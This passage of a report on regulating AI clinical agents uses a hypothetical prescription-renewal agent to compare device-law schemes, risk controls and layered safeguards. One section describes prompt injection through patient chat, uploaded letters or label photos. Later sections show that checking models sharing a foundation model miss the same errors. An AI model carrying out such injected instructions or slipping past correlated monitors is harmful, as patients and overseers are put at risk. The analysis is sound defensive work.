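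The IMDRF does not have a separate category for autonomy. Software that gives a doctor a definite diagnosis and software that diagnoses and then acts alone both fall under "treats or diagnoses". The forum instead accounts for the absence of a professional when it rates the seriousness of the situation. A serious situation counts as critical if lay people use the software without specialist support. Removing a clinician can therefore raise a product's category twice, once because the software now treats and again because the patient is on their own.

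### European Rule 11 and its proposed revision

In the European Union, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation sets the class of most medical software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in Class IIa by default. It rises to Class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to Class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Software that monitors the body has a separate test, and all other software is in Class I. A notified body has to assess the manufacturer before software in Class IIa or above can be sold.

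As worded, Rule 11 concerns harm and makes no allowance for a clinician who checks the output. It is also written for software that informs someone else's decision, which fits an autonomous agent poorly. The official guidance on software, MDCG 2019-11, softens the rule with a table that maps the IMDRF categories onto European classes. Software that drives care in a serious situation is in Class IIa, and software that treats in a critical situation is in Class III. The table's lowest class is IIa.

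In December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device regulation. Among other changes, the proposal would rewrite Rule 11 and put some software in lower classes. The current rule remains in force until the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, adopt a replacement.

Under Great Britain's older rules, many software products fall into Class I, where the manufacturer largely certifies its own device. In 2022 the government said it would bring software classification closer to the IMDRF categories. That would move much of the software into higher classes, where an approved body must assess it.

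### High-risk status under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds a second, simpler legal test. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires a notified body to assess that device. In practice, Rule 11 determines whether most medical software is high-risk. Class IIa and Class III agents fall into the same high-risk category, while Class I software is generally not high-risk unless its use is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients.

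Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep logs and design for human oversight. They can combine much of this work with their existing device assessment, so one notified body examines both.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027, a year later than most of its provisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the technical standards were not ready. The Parliament and the Council must agree to such a change, so a manufacturer should plan for 2027 unless the consolidated text of the Act gives a later date.

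The proposed revision of the device regulation would go further than a delay by moving medical devices to another part of the Act's annex. The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to products listed there, and reach them only through later measures under their own sectoral law. Manufacturers have complained of having to satisfy two overlapping regimes. Removing the overlap would leave devices with no AI-specific duties for a period, unless device law adopted such duties at once.

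### The renewal agent under each scheme

The hypothetical renewal agent shows how much these schemes differ. The table classifies stable high blood pressure as a non-serious situation and stroke prevention with apixaban as a serious one. Both classifications are assumptions, and a regulator could disagree with either.

| Scheme | Blood pressure drugs, clinician approves | Apixaban, clinician approves | Apixaban, agent acts alone |
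|---|---|---|---|
| FDA chart | Supervised action, fairly limited harm | Supervised action, severe harm | Full autonomy, severe harm |
| IMDRF | Category I | Category II | Category IV |
| Rule 11 as worded | Class IIa | Class III | Class III |
| Rule 11 with the guidance table | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class III |
| EU AI Act | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |

The schemes disagree most about an agent that renews apixaban prescriptions with a clinician's approval. Under the wording of Rule 11, the agent belongs in Class III no matter who signs the renewal, because a wrong decision about a blood thinner can kill. The guidance table takes the clinician's role into account and places the agent two classes lower. A company would want to settle the classification with its notified body before designing its clinical studies, since Class III brings much heavier scrutiny.

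Removing the approval step moves the agent from Category II to Category IV under the IMDRF scheme, because the agent now provides treatment and the patient has no professional at hand. The agent also moves one step to the right on the FDA's chart, but the change has no effect under the AI Act.

The choice of drugs can affect an agent's class more than the choice of safeguards. European law applies the strictest relevant classification to a device, so one product that renews all three drugs takes its class from apixaban. Removing apixaban could lower the agent to Class IIa on any reading of Rule 11, whereas adding a second clinician would not change its class under the rule's wording. In Great Britain, the same agent could probably enter the market in Class I under the present rules, because they were written for equipment that delivers energy or medicines to the body or measures what happens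 inside it.

Doctronic's agreement with Utah loosens physician review in three phases. Hall Render describes the relevant part of the FDA's axis as action "with varying degrees of human oversight", so the agent would move further right on the axis with each phase, even though its software stayed the same. It is hard to say when supervision ends, because a physician who reads a small sample of renewals afterwards is still supervising the system in some sense, but protects almost none of the individual patients.

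### Objections to the FDA's chart

Covington mainly objects that the chart does not tie a function's position to specific requirements. The chart does not correspond to Classes I, II and III, and although the FDA suggests that evidence could increase with risk, it does not say how much it would expect in any region. A developer can place a function on the chart and still not know whether it needs a retrospective test on old records or a prospective trial.

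Insulin dosing shows why the link to device classes is uncertain. Advice on adjusting a dose sits high on the chart, yet the FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin app through the 510(k) route, which is mostly for moderate-risk devices. The two can be reconciled because American classification depends partly on whether regulatory controls can give reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective, and a fixed algorithm chose UpDoc's doses. The chart rates danger without considering such controls, or at least has no method for taking them into account.

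The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model companies, supported using the chart's two axes to plan risk management and evidence. But in its comment to the FDA, it argued that the axes cannot determine a device's class or route to market, which existing law governs, and warned against a "de facto new classification system". The Chamber is right about the law, since a discussion paper cannot reclassify a device. Its position also suits its members, because a high position on the chart would then have no automatic consequence.

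The Chamber also objected that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device. It accepted that a disclaimer does not make an instruction less directive, but said that companies need to know what does count. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. But it also feared sharp jumps, where a small change in how a company describes its product leads to a much heavier burden and companies design around the boundary.

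Those two requests conflict. Directiveness and supervision are matters of degree, and any criterion precise enough to give a clear answer will create a cutoff that someone can design around. Worked examples would probably work better, because a reviewer can judge whether a new agent is more like the strep case or the stroke case without setting a cutoff between them. But the five examples are too few for this, and none involves renewing an existing prescription.

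The Chamber disagreed with the direction the FDA was taking on patients, and urged it not to presume higher risk just because the user is a patient. It asked the agency to consider how an output leads to clinical action, including who reviews the output and how urgent the action is. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is less risky than one that tells the patient to change a dose tonight. This is a fair refinement, but the rating is then accurate only if the reviewer can catch mistakes. In the renewal example, the clinician's review would lower the agent's risk rating even though the summary the clinician sees omits the black stools.

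Clinical organisations have put more weight on who is responsible. In a press release, the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which is compatible with regulating by autonomy and severity of harm. Its wider position is harder to fit with that approach, because Henry writes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, an article for the association, that physicians must direct health AI. Taken strictly, that would rule out fully autonomous systems however mild the possible harm, including the one in the strep example.

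Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups told the FDA technology companies should be accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because they are best equipped to evaluate them. This matters for the supervised part of the chart because, if a clinician's approval lowers the risk rating, the manufacturer may need less evidence while the clinic takes on more of the checking.

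## How device law treats safeguards

Whatever an agent's risk class, its manufacturer must keep a risk management file that explains what could go wrong and what prevents it. Most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the risk management standard for all medical devices, including software. The FDA recognises the standard but does not require it. In the European Union it is a harmonised standard, so a manufacturer that follows it can normally presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements.

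### The ISO 14971 process

ISO 14971 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes someone to a hazard. For the hypothetical agent that renews amlodipine, lisinopril and apixaban, one hazard is apixaban's effect on clotting. The hazardous situation arises when a patient who is already bleeding receives another 90 days of the drug, and the harm is a haemorrhage.

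van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, describes the process from the first plan to the monitoring of devices in use. For the renewal agent it would run roughly like this:

1. The company decides which risks it will accept before it estimates any of them. Senior managers set the policy for these criteria, which must reflect regulations, relevant standards and the state of the art.
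2. It lists the hazards, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse, such as a patient hiding a nosebleed to avoid a clinic visit.
3. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm and compares the result with its criteria.
4. It selects risk controls in a set order of preference.
5. It verifies that each control is in the product and that it works.
6. It checks whether the controls have created new hazards.
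7. It judges the residual risk, for each hazard and for the whole device, and revisits that judgement as information arrives from use.

The file has to link every hazard to its controls and to the risk that remains. A reviewer who asks about bleeding should be able to find the rule that addresses it, the test of that rule and the company's reasons for accepting what the rule misses.

*Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, explains the order of preference for risk controls. The first choice is a design that makes the hazardous situation impossible, such as a casing that keeps an electrical device's high-voltage parts out of reach. The second is protective measures, such as lead screens and alarms, which make harm less likely or less severe. The last is information for safety, which includes warnings, instructions and training.

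Verifying a control means checking separately that it runs and that it works. Server logs could show that the renewal agent's checking model runs on every proposed renewal, but not whether it catches unsafe ones. To measure that, the company could plant remarks like the one about black stools in test conversations and count how many renewals the model stops.

The search for new hazards has to include wrongful refusals. A rule that blocks apixaban whenever a kidney test is a week overdue will prevent some overdoses, but it will also stop some patients from getting a drug they need.

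If the risk is still too high and further controls are not practicable, the manufacturer may weigh that risk against the device's benefits. According to BSI, if the benefits do not outweigh the risk, the manufacturer must modify the device, narrow its intended use or abandon development. For the renewal agent, narrowing the intended use could mean excluding apixaban.

### The same order in European law

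European law makes this preference a duty. Annex I of the EU device regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires manufacturers to choose controls "in the following order of priority": safe design and manufacture, then protective measures for risks they cannot eliminate, then information and training. A warning therefore cannot replace a feasible design change. If the company can add a fixed question about bleeding and block the renewal when the patient says yes, it cannot just warn patients that the agent can miss signs of bleeding. It would still have to tell them about any remaining risk.

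According to NAMSA's *Risk Management for MDR*, ISO 14971 lets a manufacturer leave an acceptable risk alone, while the regulation requires manufacturers to reduce every risk as far as possible. Van Vroonhoven sees no substantive difference between the two texts and expects manufacturers to include such legal requirements in their own acceptance criteria. Either way, a company selling in Europe should not stop at the first safeguard that brings a risk under its own limit. The regulation does not demand reductions that would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. For example, making an agent refuse every apixaban request would prevent it from renewing the drug for a bleeding patient, but would also make the agent useless.

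The EU AI Act has a similar list in its article on risk management. The European Commission's *Article 9*, an online version of the amended text, starts with eliminating or reducing risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Although the article does not use the word "priority", its second item, control measures, applies only to risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The third item is information and training.

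Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider sets beforehand. Providers must consider how the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include human oversight and accuracy, interact when they apply together. A provider that ignored whether its safeguards could fail together would have trouble showing that it had considered this interaction, although the Act does not quite require it to test for such failures.

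A 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that AI-enabled devices remain under the high-risk rules after the political agreement of May 2026.

### Software safety classes

IEC 62304 is the international standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. It sorts software into three safety classes, which are separate from the legal device classes:

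- **Class A** software cannot contribute to a hazardous situation, or the resulting risk is acceptable once controls outside the software are taken into account.
- **Class B** software can contribute to an unacceptable risk, but only of non-serious injury.
- **Class C** software can contribute to an unacceptable risk of death or serious injury.

The class determines how much the manufacturer has to document and check. Class C, for instance, requires a detailed design for each software unit. When assigning a class, the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail. This assumption is used only for classification and is not an estimate of how often the software fails. The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, says that manufacturers tend to overlook this.

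A control outside the software can lower the software's class. Since a 2015 amendment, this control can be hardware, an independent software system or a health care procedure. The renewal agent would start in Class C, because a wrong apixaban renewal can kill. If the company could show that the clinician's approval made the remaining risk acceptable, the software would, on a literal reading, move straight to Class A, because the possible injury is too serious for Class B. This safeguard depends on how carefully busy clinicians read, so a reviewer should ask for evidence that they catch the agent's errors before accepting such a large reduction.

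The rule check and the checking model don't justify this reduction if they are parts of the same software system. The manufacturer can still give parts of a system different classes if it segregates them so that a fault in one cannot affect the other. It must also explain why the separation is effective. The standard's example is software running on different processors that share no resources.

The company could segregate the renewal agent's rule check by running it as a separate service that reads the dose and kidney result directly from the clinic's record. The agent could not change those inputs or send a prescription without passing the check. If the check relied on the agent's statement of the last dose, a misreading by the agent would make the check fail too. The checking model would be harder to call segregated if it were the same foundation model as the agent with a different prompt,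 because both would have the same learned weaknesses and supplier.

Foundation models are also a poor fit for the standard's rules on components that the manufacturer did not develop under a documented process. For Classes B and C, the manufacturer must specify what such a component has to do and review any published list of its known faults. This works for a database with numbered bugs, but a language model's most important faults are tendencies, such as overlooking a symptom in a long answer, which the manufacturer will probably have to find by testing.

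The 2006 edition of IEC 62304, amended in 2015, is still in force. A first attempt at a second edition failed around the start of 2022. In July 2026, the Johner Institute reported that the working group had received almost 1,500 comments on a new draft, was preparing another, and might not publish the final standard until 2029. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), updated in October, cautions that manufacturers cannot claim conformity with the draft in place of the published edition. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), the draft would replace the three classes with two levels, the higher covering Classes B and C.

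### Sorting the renewal agent's safeguards

ISO 14971's three kinds of control suit some of the renewal agent's safeguards better than others. The table gives the most natural reading.

| Safeguard | Kind of control | What the company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| No technical means to prescribe another drug, raise a dose or exceed 90 days | Safe design | The prescribing system rejects any such order |
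| Rule check | Protective measure | It blocks every case that meets its conditions |
| Checking model | Protective measure, if it can stop a renewal | How many planted errors it catches |
| Clinician's approval | Protective measure outside the software, supported by training | Clinicians notice errors in realistic conditions |
| Warnings to patients and clinicians | Information for safety | People understand them and act on them |
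| Monitoring across clinics | Part of the work after release | Staff detect problems and correct them |
| Off switch | Protective measure | Someone has the authority to use it and does so in time |

The limits on the agent's actions are the strongest of these safeguards because they hold however badly the model reasons. But they do not prevent the most dangerous error, which is renewing apixaban at the same dose for a woman who is bleeding. The agent is permitted to do that, so the protective measures have to prevent it.

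A prompt instruction such as "never renew apixaban if the patient reports bleeding" is harder to classify. It looks like a design measure because the company writes it as part of the product, but it does not make the hazardous situation impossible, since the model may overlook the patient's remark or fail to apply the instruction. In some ways it is closer to a warning label that the software reads, although ISO 14971's information for safety is meant for users. The most defensible approach is to treat the instruction as part of the agent's ordinary behaviour and measure the error rate with it in place. Listing it as a separate control would require evidence that it prevents errors.

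A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It could count as a protective measure because it can lower the probability of harm. However, the foundation model's developer usually controls it and may change it in an update, so the manufacturer would need to test it in the finished product and again after each change of model. The manufacturer also has to check for excessive refusals. Innolitics notes that, under the FDA's discussion paper, over-refusal would count as a failure in tests of whether a device stays within its scope.

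A checking model has a better claim to be a protective measure, provided that it must approve each renewal before it is sent and the agent cannot overrule it. If the model only sends comments back to the agent, the agent still makes the decision.

### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc, an insulin app, is a real example of how a manufacturer can divide this work. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under number K253281, 85 days after receiving the application on 29 September, and published the company's summary with the clearance letter (FDA, 2025). The agency cleared UpDoc as a prescription-only Class II drug dose calculator because it was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an insulin calculator that patients operate by keypad.

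A clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment method and the blood glucose targets. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by keypad, text chat or voice. A cloud application contains a "Conversation Service", also called the UpDoc Agent, and a "Clinical Service". The software calculates the next dose solely from the clinician's protocol.

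The system applies several fixed safeguards to this calculation. By default, a dose cannot change by more than 20% at a time, though the clinician may set a different limit. Repeated dose decreases trigger a clinician's review. UpDoc records symptoms but does not interpret them. If a patient reports a symptom that the protocol does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

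The FDA's records do not mention a language model, so the evidence for where it sits in the device is indirect. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* draws on a patent that keeps the dose logic in a clinical algorithm, outside the model. Most likely, the Conversation Service uses the language model and the Clinical Service is the fixed protocol. Innolitics had to assume that the product in the company's announcement was the one the FDA had cleared.

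There is much stronger evidence that dosing is fixed. The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA records in its decision summary that every change under the plan must "maintain deterministic insulin dosing logic", meaning that the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan lets the company add languages, insulin products and ways of entering data without a new application, if the updated software passes all its tests. The listed changes do not include replacing a language model.

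Digital Health Insights' *With UpDoc clearance, FDA sets path for care augmented by AI* (2026) concludes that the agency is moving towards products with a narrow scope and predetermined clinical parameters. That is plausible, but one clearance is weak evidence. Clearance through the 510(k) route depends on similarity to an older device, so the company had good reason to keep its dosing close to d-Nav's, regardless of the FDA's view of language models. The clearance shows that the FDA accepts this design, but not whether it would reject an agent whose model makes the treatment decision.

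Errors in the conversation can still cause harm under the fixed protocol. If the software recorded a glucose reading of 70 as 170, the protocol could raise the dose of a patient who needed less insulin. The 20% limit would reduce the harm but wouldn't reveal the mistake. The symptom lock works only if the software records the symptom. A manufacturer using this design would need to test how accurately the software turns the conversation into data, and could have the patient confirm each value on the screen.

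In the renewal agent, the model makes the decision and rules check that decision, which is the opposite of UpDoc's arrangement. The company could instead have the model collect answers to fixed questions about bleeding, falls and new medicines, and have ordinary code decide whether to renew, as UpDoc does. If the model recorded the woman's remark about black stools, the code would then stop the renewal, even if the model didn't recognize the remark as a possible sign of bleeding.

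### Whether each layer should earn credit

The FDA's discussion paper considers testing the finished product as patients or clinicians would use it. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency as excluding tests of the foundation model alone "or other isolated subcomponent". Wilson Sonsini explains that prompts, retrieved documents, guardrails, workflow and the user interface can all affect performance. For example, a foundation model that answers medical exam questions well may do badly in a product that gives it an outdated medication list.

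This approach leaves open whether a manufacturer should get credit for each safeguard, for example by facing lighter evidence requirements because it has added a checking model. One argument for credit is that ISO 14971 already requires manufacturers to verify every control. Testing layers separately also shows which one is weak and can reveal rare failures. An ordinary trial of the whole agent may include few patients who are bleeding, while a test of the checking model can include hundreds of simulated ones. If regulators looked only at the final result, companies might have less reason to build safeguards against events too rare to appear in the trial.

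The argument against crediting each safeguard separately is that patients experience only the combined result. A checking model that catches 90% of planted errors may catch far fewer of the agent's real errors, especially if it shares a foundation model with the agent. Adding up credit for each layer would count the same protection twice. It could also encourage companies to add cheap safeguards, such as a second and third checking model, that might look impressive in the file but add little except delays and false alarms.

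A regulator can meet both arguments by basing its main decision on the whole device and crediting a layer only for what it adds to the others. The company could run the same test cases with the checking model on and then off, and count the additional dangerous renewals it stops. A layer that made no measurable difference could remain in the product, but the company couldn't use it to justify weaker evidence elsewhere. Rare dangers would still need their own tests, using cases as close to real conversations as possible.

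Lenz points out that acceptance criteria should come from design inputs, the written requirements a device must meet, and that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write these requirements for generative products. For example, the requirement "The agent must recognise bleeding" is too vague to test. A usable requirement would specify which descriptions of bleeding count, how the agent must respond to them and how often it may fail.

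### Agents that read untrusted text

Device makers also have duties to protect against deliberate attacks, such as those that outside testers tried on Doctronic's system. Since 2023, American law has required them to address cybersecurity in their applications to the FDA if a device connects to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. They generally need a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale, development processes that give reasonable assurance of security, a way to deliver updates and patches, and a list of the device's software components. UpDoc's application included cybersecurity testing under the agency's guidance.

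An agent adds an unusual weakness because it reads text that other people control. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in material that the model should treat as information. A patient could type them into the chat, or someone could hide them in an uploaded letter or a photograph of a label. A language model cannot reliably distinguish these instructions from the company's own. A component list would name the foundation model but would not show how easily hostile text can steer it.

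ISO 14971 partly covers deliberate misuse, since the foreseeable misuse it addresses can be intentional. But a probability estimate from past use is of little value once an attacker finds a method that works, because the attacker can repeat and share it. The incentive to attack also depends on the drug. Few people would trick an agent into renewing amlodipine, but many might try if it could prescribe opioids.

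According to Innolitics, the FDA's proposed tests would include prompt injection, emotional manipulation and conversations that gradually draw a device outside its scope. Passing them would be useful evidence, though attackers can invent methods that the tests don't cover. The order of controls is also a good guide to defending against these attacks. Text that manipulates the agent may also manipulate a checking model that reads the same conversation, but it cannot change a dose that ordinary code takes from the clinic's record. It also cannot get an opioid prescribed if the prescribing system accepts only three non-opioid drugs from the agent.

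## How much protection several layers give together

Suppose the hypothetical renewal agent's rule check, checking model and clinician each miss 10% of dangerous renewals. If they fail independently, the checking model misses a tenth of what the rule check let through, and the clinician misses a tenth of the remainder, so one dangerous renewal in 1,000 reaches the pharmacy. This multiplication is the usual argument for layering, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth".

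The multiplication is valid only if the checking model performs as well on renewals the rule check missed as on the others. It usually performs worse, because whatever caused the rule check to miss a renewal may also cause the model to miss it.

### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem with backup pumps and generators, and in the 1970s they developed the beta-factor model to deal with it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes it as the first model applied to common-cause failures in practical risk studies. The model divides each component's failures into a fraction, called beta (β), that comes from causes that disable all the components at once, and a remainder that occurs independently in each component.

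For three layers that each miss a share Q of errors, the combined miss rate is approximately:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

If Q is 10% and a tenth of each layer's misses share one cause, this gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³, or 1.07%, which is roughly ten times the 0.1% for independent layers. The next table shows what happens if the company then tries to improve the system.

| Arrangement | Combined miss rate |
|---|---|
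| Three independent layers, each missing 10% | 0.10% |
| Three layers, a tenth of misses shared | 1.07% |
| The same, plus a fourth layer of the same kind | 1.01% |
| Three layers, with the shared fraction halved | 0.59% |
| Three layers, with each layer's miss rate halved | 0.51% |

The fourth layer adds almost no protection, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, which defeats it too. Halving the shared fraction helps almost as much as making every layer twice as good.

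The model is crude because real common causes do not always defeat every component. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission manual describes it as reasonably accurate, if slightly pessimistic, for up to three or four redundant components, and recommends models with more parameters beyond that. Beta could also be estimated from the operating history of many nuclear plants. The maker of a new clinical agent has no such history and would have to measure the overlap itself.

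Software makes the problem of shared defects worse. When two pumps share a defect, they often fail at different times, so staff may find the first failure before the second occurs. But Wyman and Johnson warned in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design* that identical software in identical reactor protection channels can fail simultaneously. A second copy of the same checking model carries a similar risk.

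Layers can also fail together without sharing any defect, because some cases are harder than others. Suppose one dangerous renewal in ten is hard to spot, and each of three layers misses 55% of those and 5% of the rest. Each layer still misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, about 1.7% of dangerous renewals get past all three, and almost all of these are the hard cases. The woman who mentions black stools halfway through an answer about her knee is a hard case for any layer that has to read the conversation.

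### Errors over a long task

Each added step in a task lowers the chance of finishing without an error, because the success rates of the steps multiply. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will make at least one error in about 9.5% of 20-step runs (1 − 0.995²⁰). Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% would cut that to about 2%.

If 9.5% of runs contain a dangerous error and the three layers of safeguards miss 1.07% of those runs, about 100 in every 100,000 runs get through with a dangerous error, compared with about 10 if the layers were independent. This calculation is pessimistic because it treats every error as dangerous. It also assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated. If one misread label causes five later mistakes, the errors cluster in fewer runs, and an agent with the same average accuracy per step completes more runs without any error.

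Layers that work independently give more protection, but they also raise more false alarms in total than layers whose mistakes overlap. If three layers each wrongly stop 2% of safe renewals, and do so independently, together they stop 5.9%.

### Why layers built on AI share causes

Language models from different companies learn from much the same material. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar architecture explain this, but it does not separate their effects.

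Layers that work in completely different ways can still all miss an error if they rely on the same wrong input. Suppose a cardiologist halved a patient's apixaban dose last month but the clinic's record still shows the old one. The agent proposes the old dose, the rule check confirms that it matches the record, the checking model flags nothing, and the clinician sees nothing odd. The error gets through even though every layer worked as designed. Missing information has the same effect. If the patient never mentions the ibuprofen she bought without a prescription, no layer that relies on the record and the conversation can detect it.

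A supplier can also change several layers at once. If the agent and its checking model use the same foundation model, one update may alter both, and the company may not notice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, requested a particular model for a series of tests, but in 50 of 112 batches the vendor's service answered with a different version. In 36 of those batches, the only sign of the change was a field in the response that named the model.

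### How often language models make the same mistakes

In the largest of these studies, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two of these models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. The other leaderboard covered 349 models, and most of its questions had ten options. There, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

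As expected, models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More worryingly, so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but the agent and its checker may share a larger fraction of them. When the researchers had models grade one another, a grader tended to overrate models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. A checking model that approves renewals could fail in the same way.

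Adding more models gives little extra protection if their errors overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on the same 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. A standard formula gives the number of effective votes as k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation here was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes.

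The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge 71.8%. On two further sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. These were language puzzles, many of which also divide human readers, so models' errors might overlap less on clear clinical dangers. But the number of effective votes stayed between 2 and 2.5 on every task Kohli tried.

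Yang's experiment was not clinical, but it is closer to a test of an agent's safeguards. It tested checks that decide whether a software agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. The checks were supposed to block 560 of the 1,119 actions. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that matched patterns in the text, and the others were language models.

| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected joint misses if independent | Observed joint misses |
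|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second language model missed about half of the dangerous actions that the first had missed. Two language models were equivalent to roughly 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, depending on the pair, while the rules plus one model were equivalent to about two. This is good evidence for combining different kinds of checks, though Yang cautions that the data did not prove that the rules and models were independent.

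A different kind of check also has to work well. The rules missed 53% of the actions they should have blocked in a field they did not cover well. When Yang added a package of rules for that field, the rules' own miss rate across the whole test fell by a fifth. But the package caught nothing that a panel of three language models had let through, so it added no protection to the panel.

### Clinical systems with several models

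*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of how often AI recommendations could harm patients. It uses 100 real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, plus 1,000 variants. Specialists and other physicians rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Depending on the model, following its advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst model.

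The researchers then tested three leading models in setups where a model reviewed its own answer, revised another model's answer, or merged several answers. Combining models did not always help. Review by a different company's model beat self-review by 2.6 points on a score that rewards needed actions and penalises harmful ones, which suggests that the models shared only some of their errors. But the choice of final reviewer mattered more than the mix of companies, and a weak model in that role could spoil a good answer.

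More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an urgent test. Many safeguards are better at stopping bad actions than at catching omissions. A rule can block a dangerous dose, but if the agent never considers a kidney test, the rules won't catch the omission unless one of them requires that test.

In *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) tested a system they designed, which assigns AI agents to roles such as nurse, physician and specialist in three tiers. The lower tiers pass difficult cases upwards. In tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system beat the next-best method by 0.7 to 4.9 points on the four benchmarks scored as percentages. Simple majority voting sometimes did worse than a single model. On one test of health knowledge, majority voting scored 85.2%, compared with 90.8% for one model with no special prompting.

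The developers also removed the tiers one at a time. Performance fell most without the first tier and least without the third, but the comparison is uneven because the first tier had three agents and the third only one. The strongest models helped most in the first tier, whereas in NOHARM the strongest model worked best at the end. The difference is probably because most cases never left the first tier, so in both systems the strongest model was most useful where the final decision was usually made.

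Several 2026 studies, mostly by the systems' own developers, report larger gains. *CareGuardAI* (2026) describes a set of safeguards for chatbots that answer patients, with separate checks for clinical risk and false content. In the developers' tests, safety violations fell from 19.7% to 2.8%. Removing a single component left as few as 39% of answers fit to send, and incomplete versions tended to over-restrict answers without correcting their errors. A safeguard that helps in the full system can therefore do harm when another part is missing. In eye care, *Deliberative multi-agent large language models improve clinical reasoning in ophthalmology* (2026) compares 12 single models with three councils of four models each on 100 written cases and reports better reasoning from the councils.

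Giving a system new information may be more useful than adding another agent. In *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) collected 103 exam questions whose once-correct answers name drugs that regulators have since banned or withdrawn. Their system uses five agents that run on the same language model. If that model learned that one of these drugs was standard treatment, all five agents start with the same outdated information, and a sixth would too. The researchers therefore gave the system current regulatory data, which can contradict what the model learned.

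These results come from benchmarks and simulations. Doctronic's early results in Utah cannot fill that gap, because physicians approved every renewal.

### Rules and a checking model in simulated radiology

The most detailed test of layered safeguards for clinical agents comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) had six agents, each built on a different model, write to simulated patient records. The agents noted urgent findings, prepared summaries for cancer meetings and updated follow-up plans. Most of the 48 invented scenarios also had a second version with one misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent worked through every version at each of three levels of protection, for a total of 1,638 runs.

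| Safeguards | Runs with a serious error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic permissions only | 19.4% | None | Not applicable |
| Permissions and 11 fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 36% |
| Permissions, rules and a checking model | 13.2% | 595 | 32% |

Together the rules and the checking model removed about a third of the serious errors. The remaining two-thirds is far above the 10% miss rates used in textbook arithmetic. The effect of the rules alone was small enough to be due to chance. The choice of agent made more difference than the safeguards. With permissions only, the best agent made a serious error in 7.3% of runs and the worst in 27.1%.

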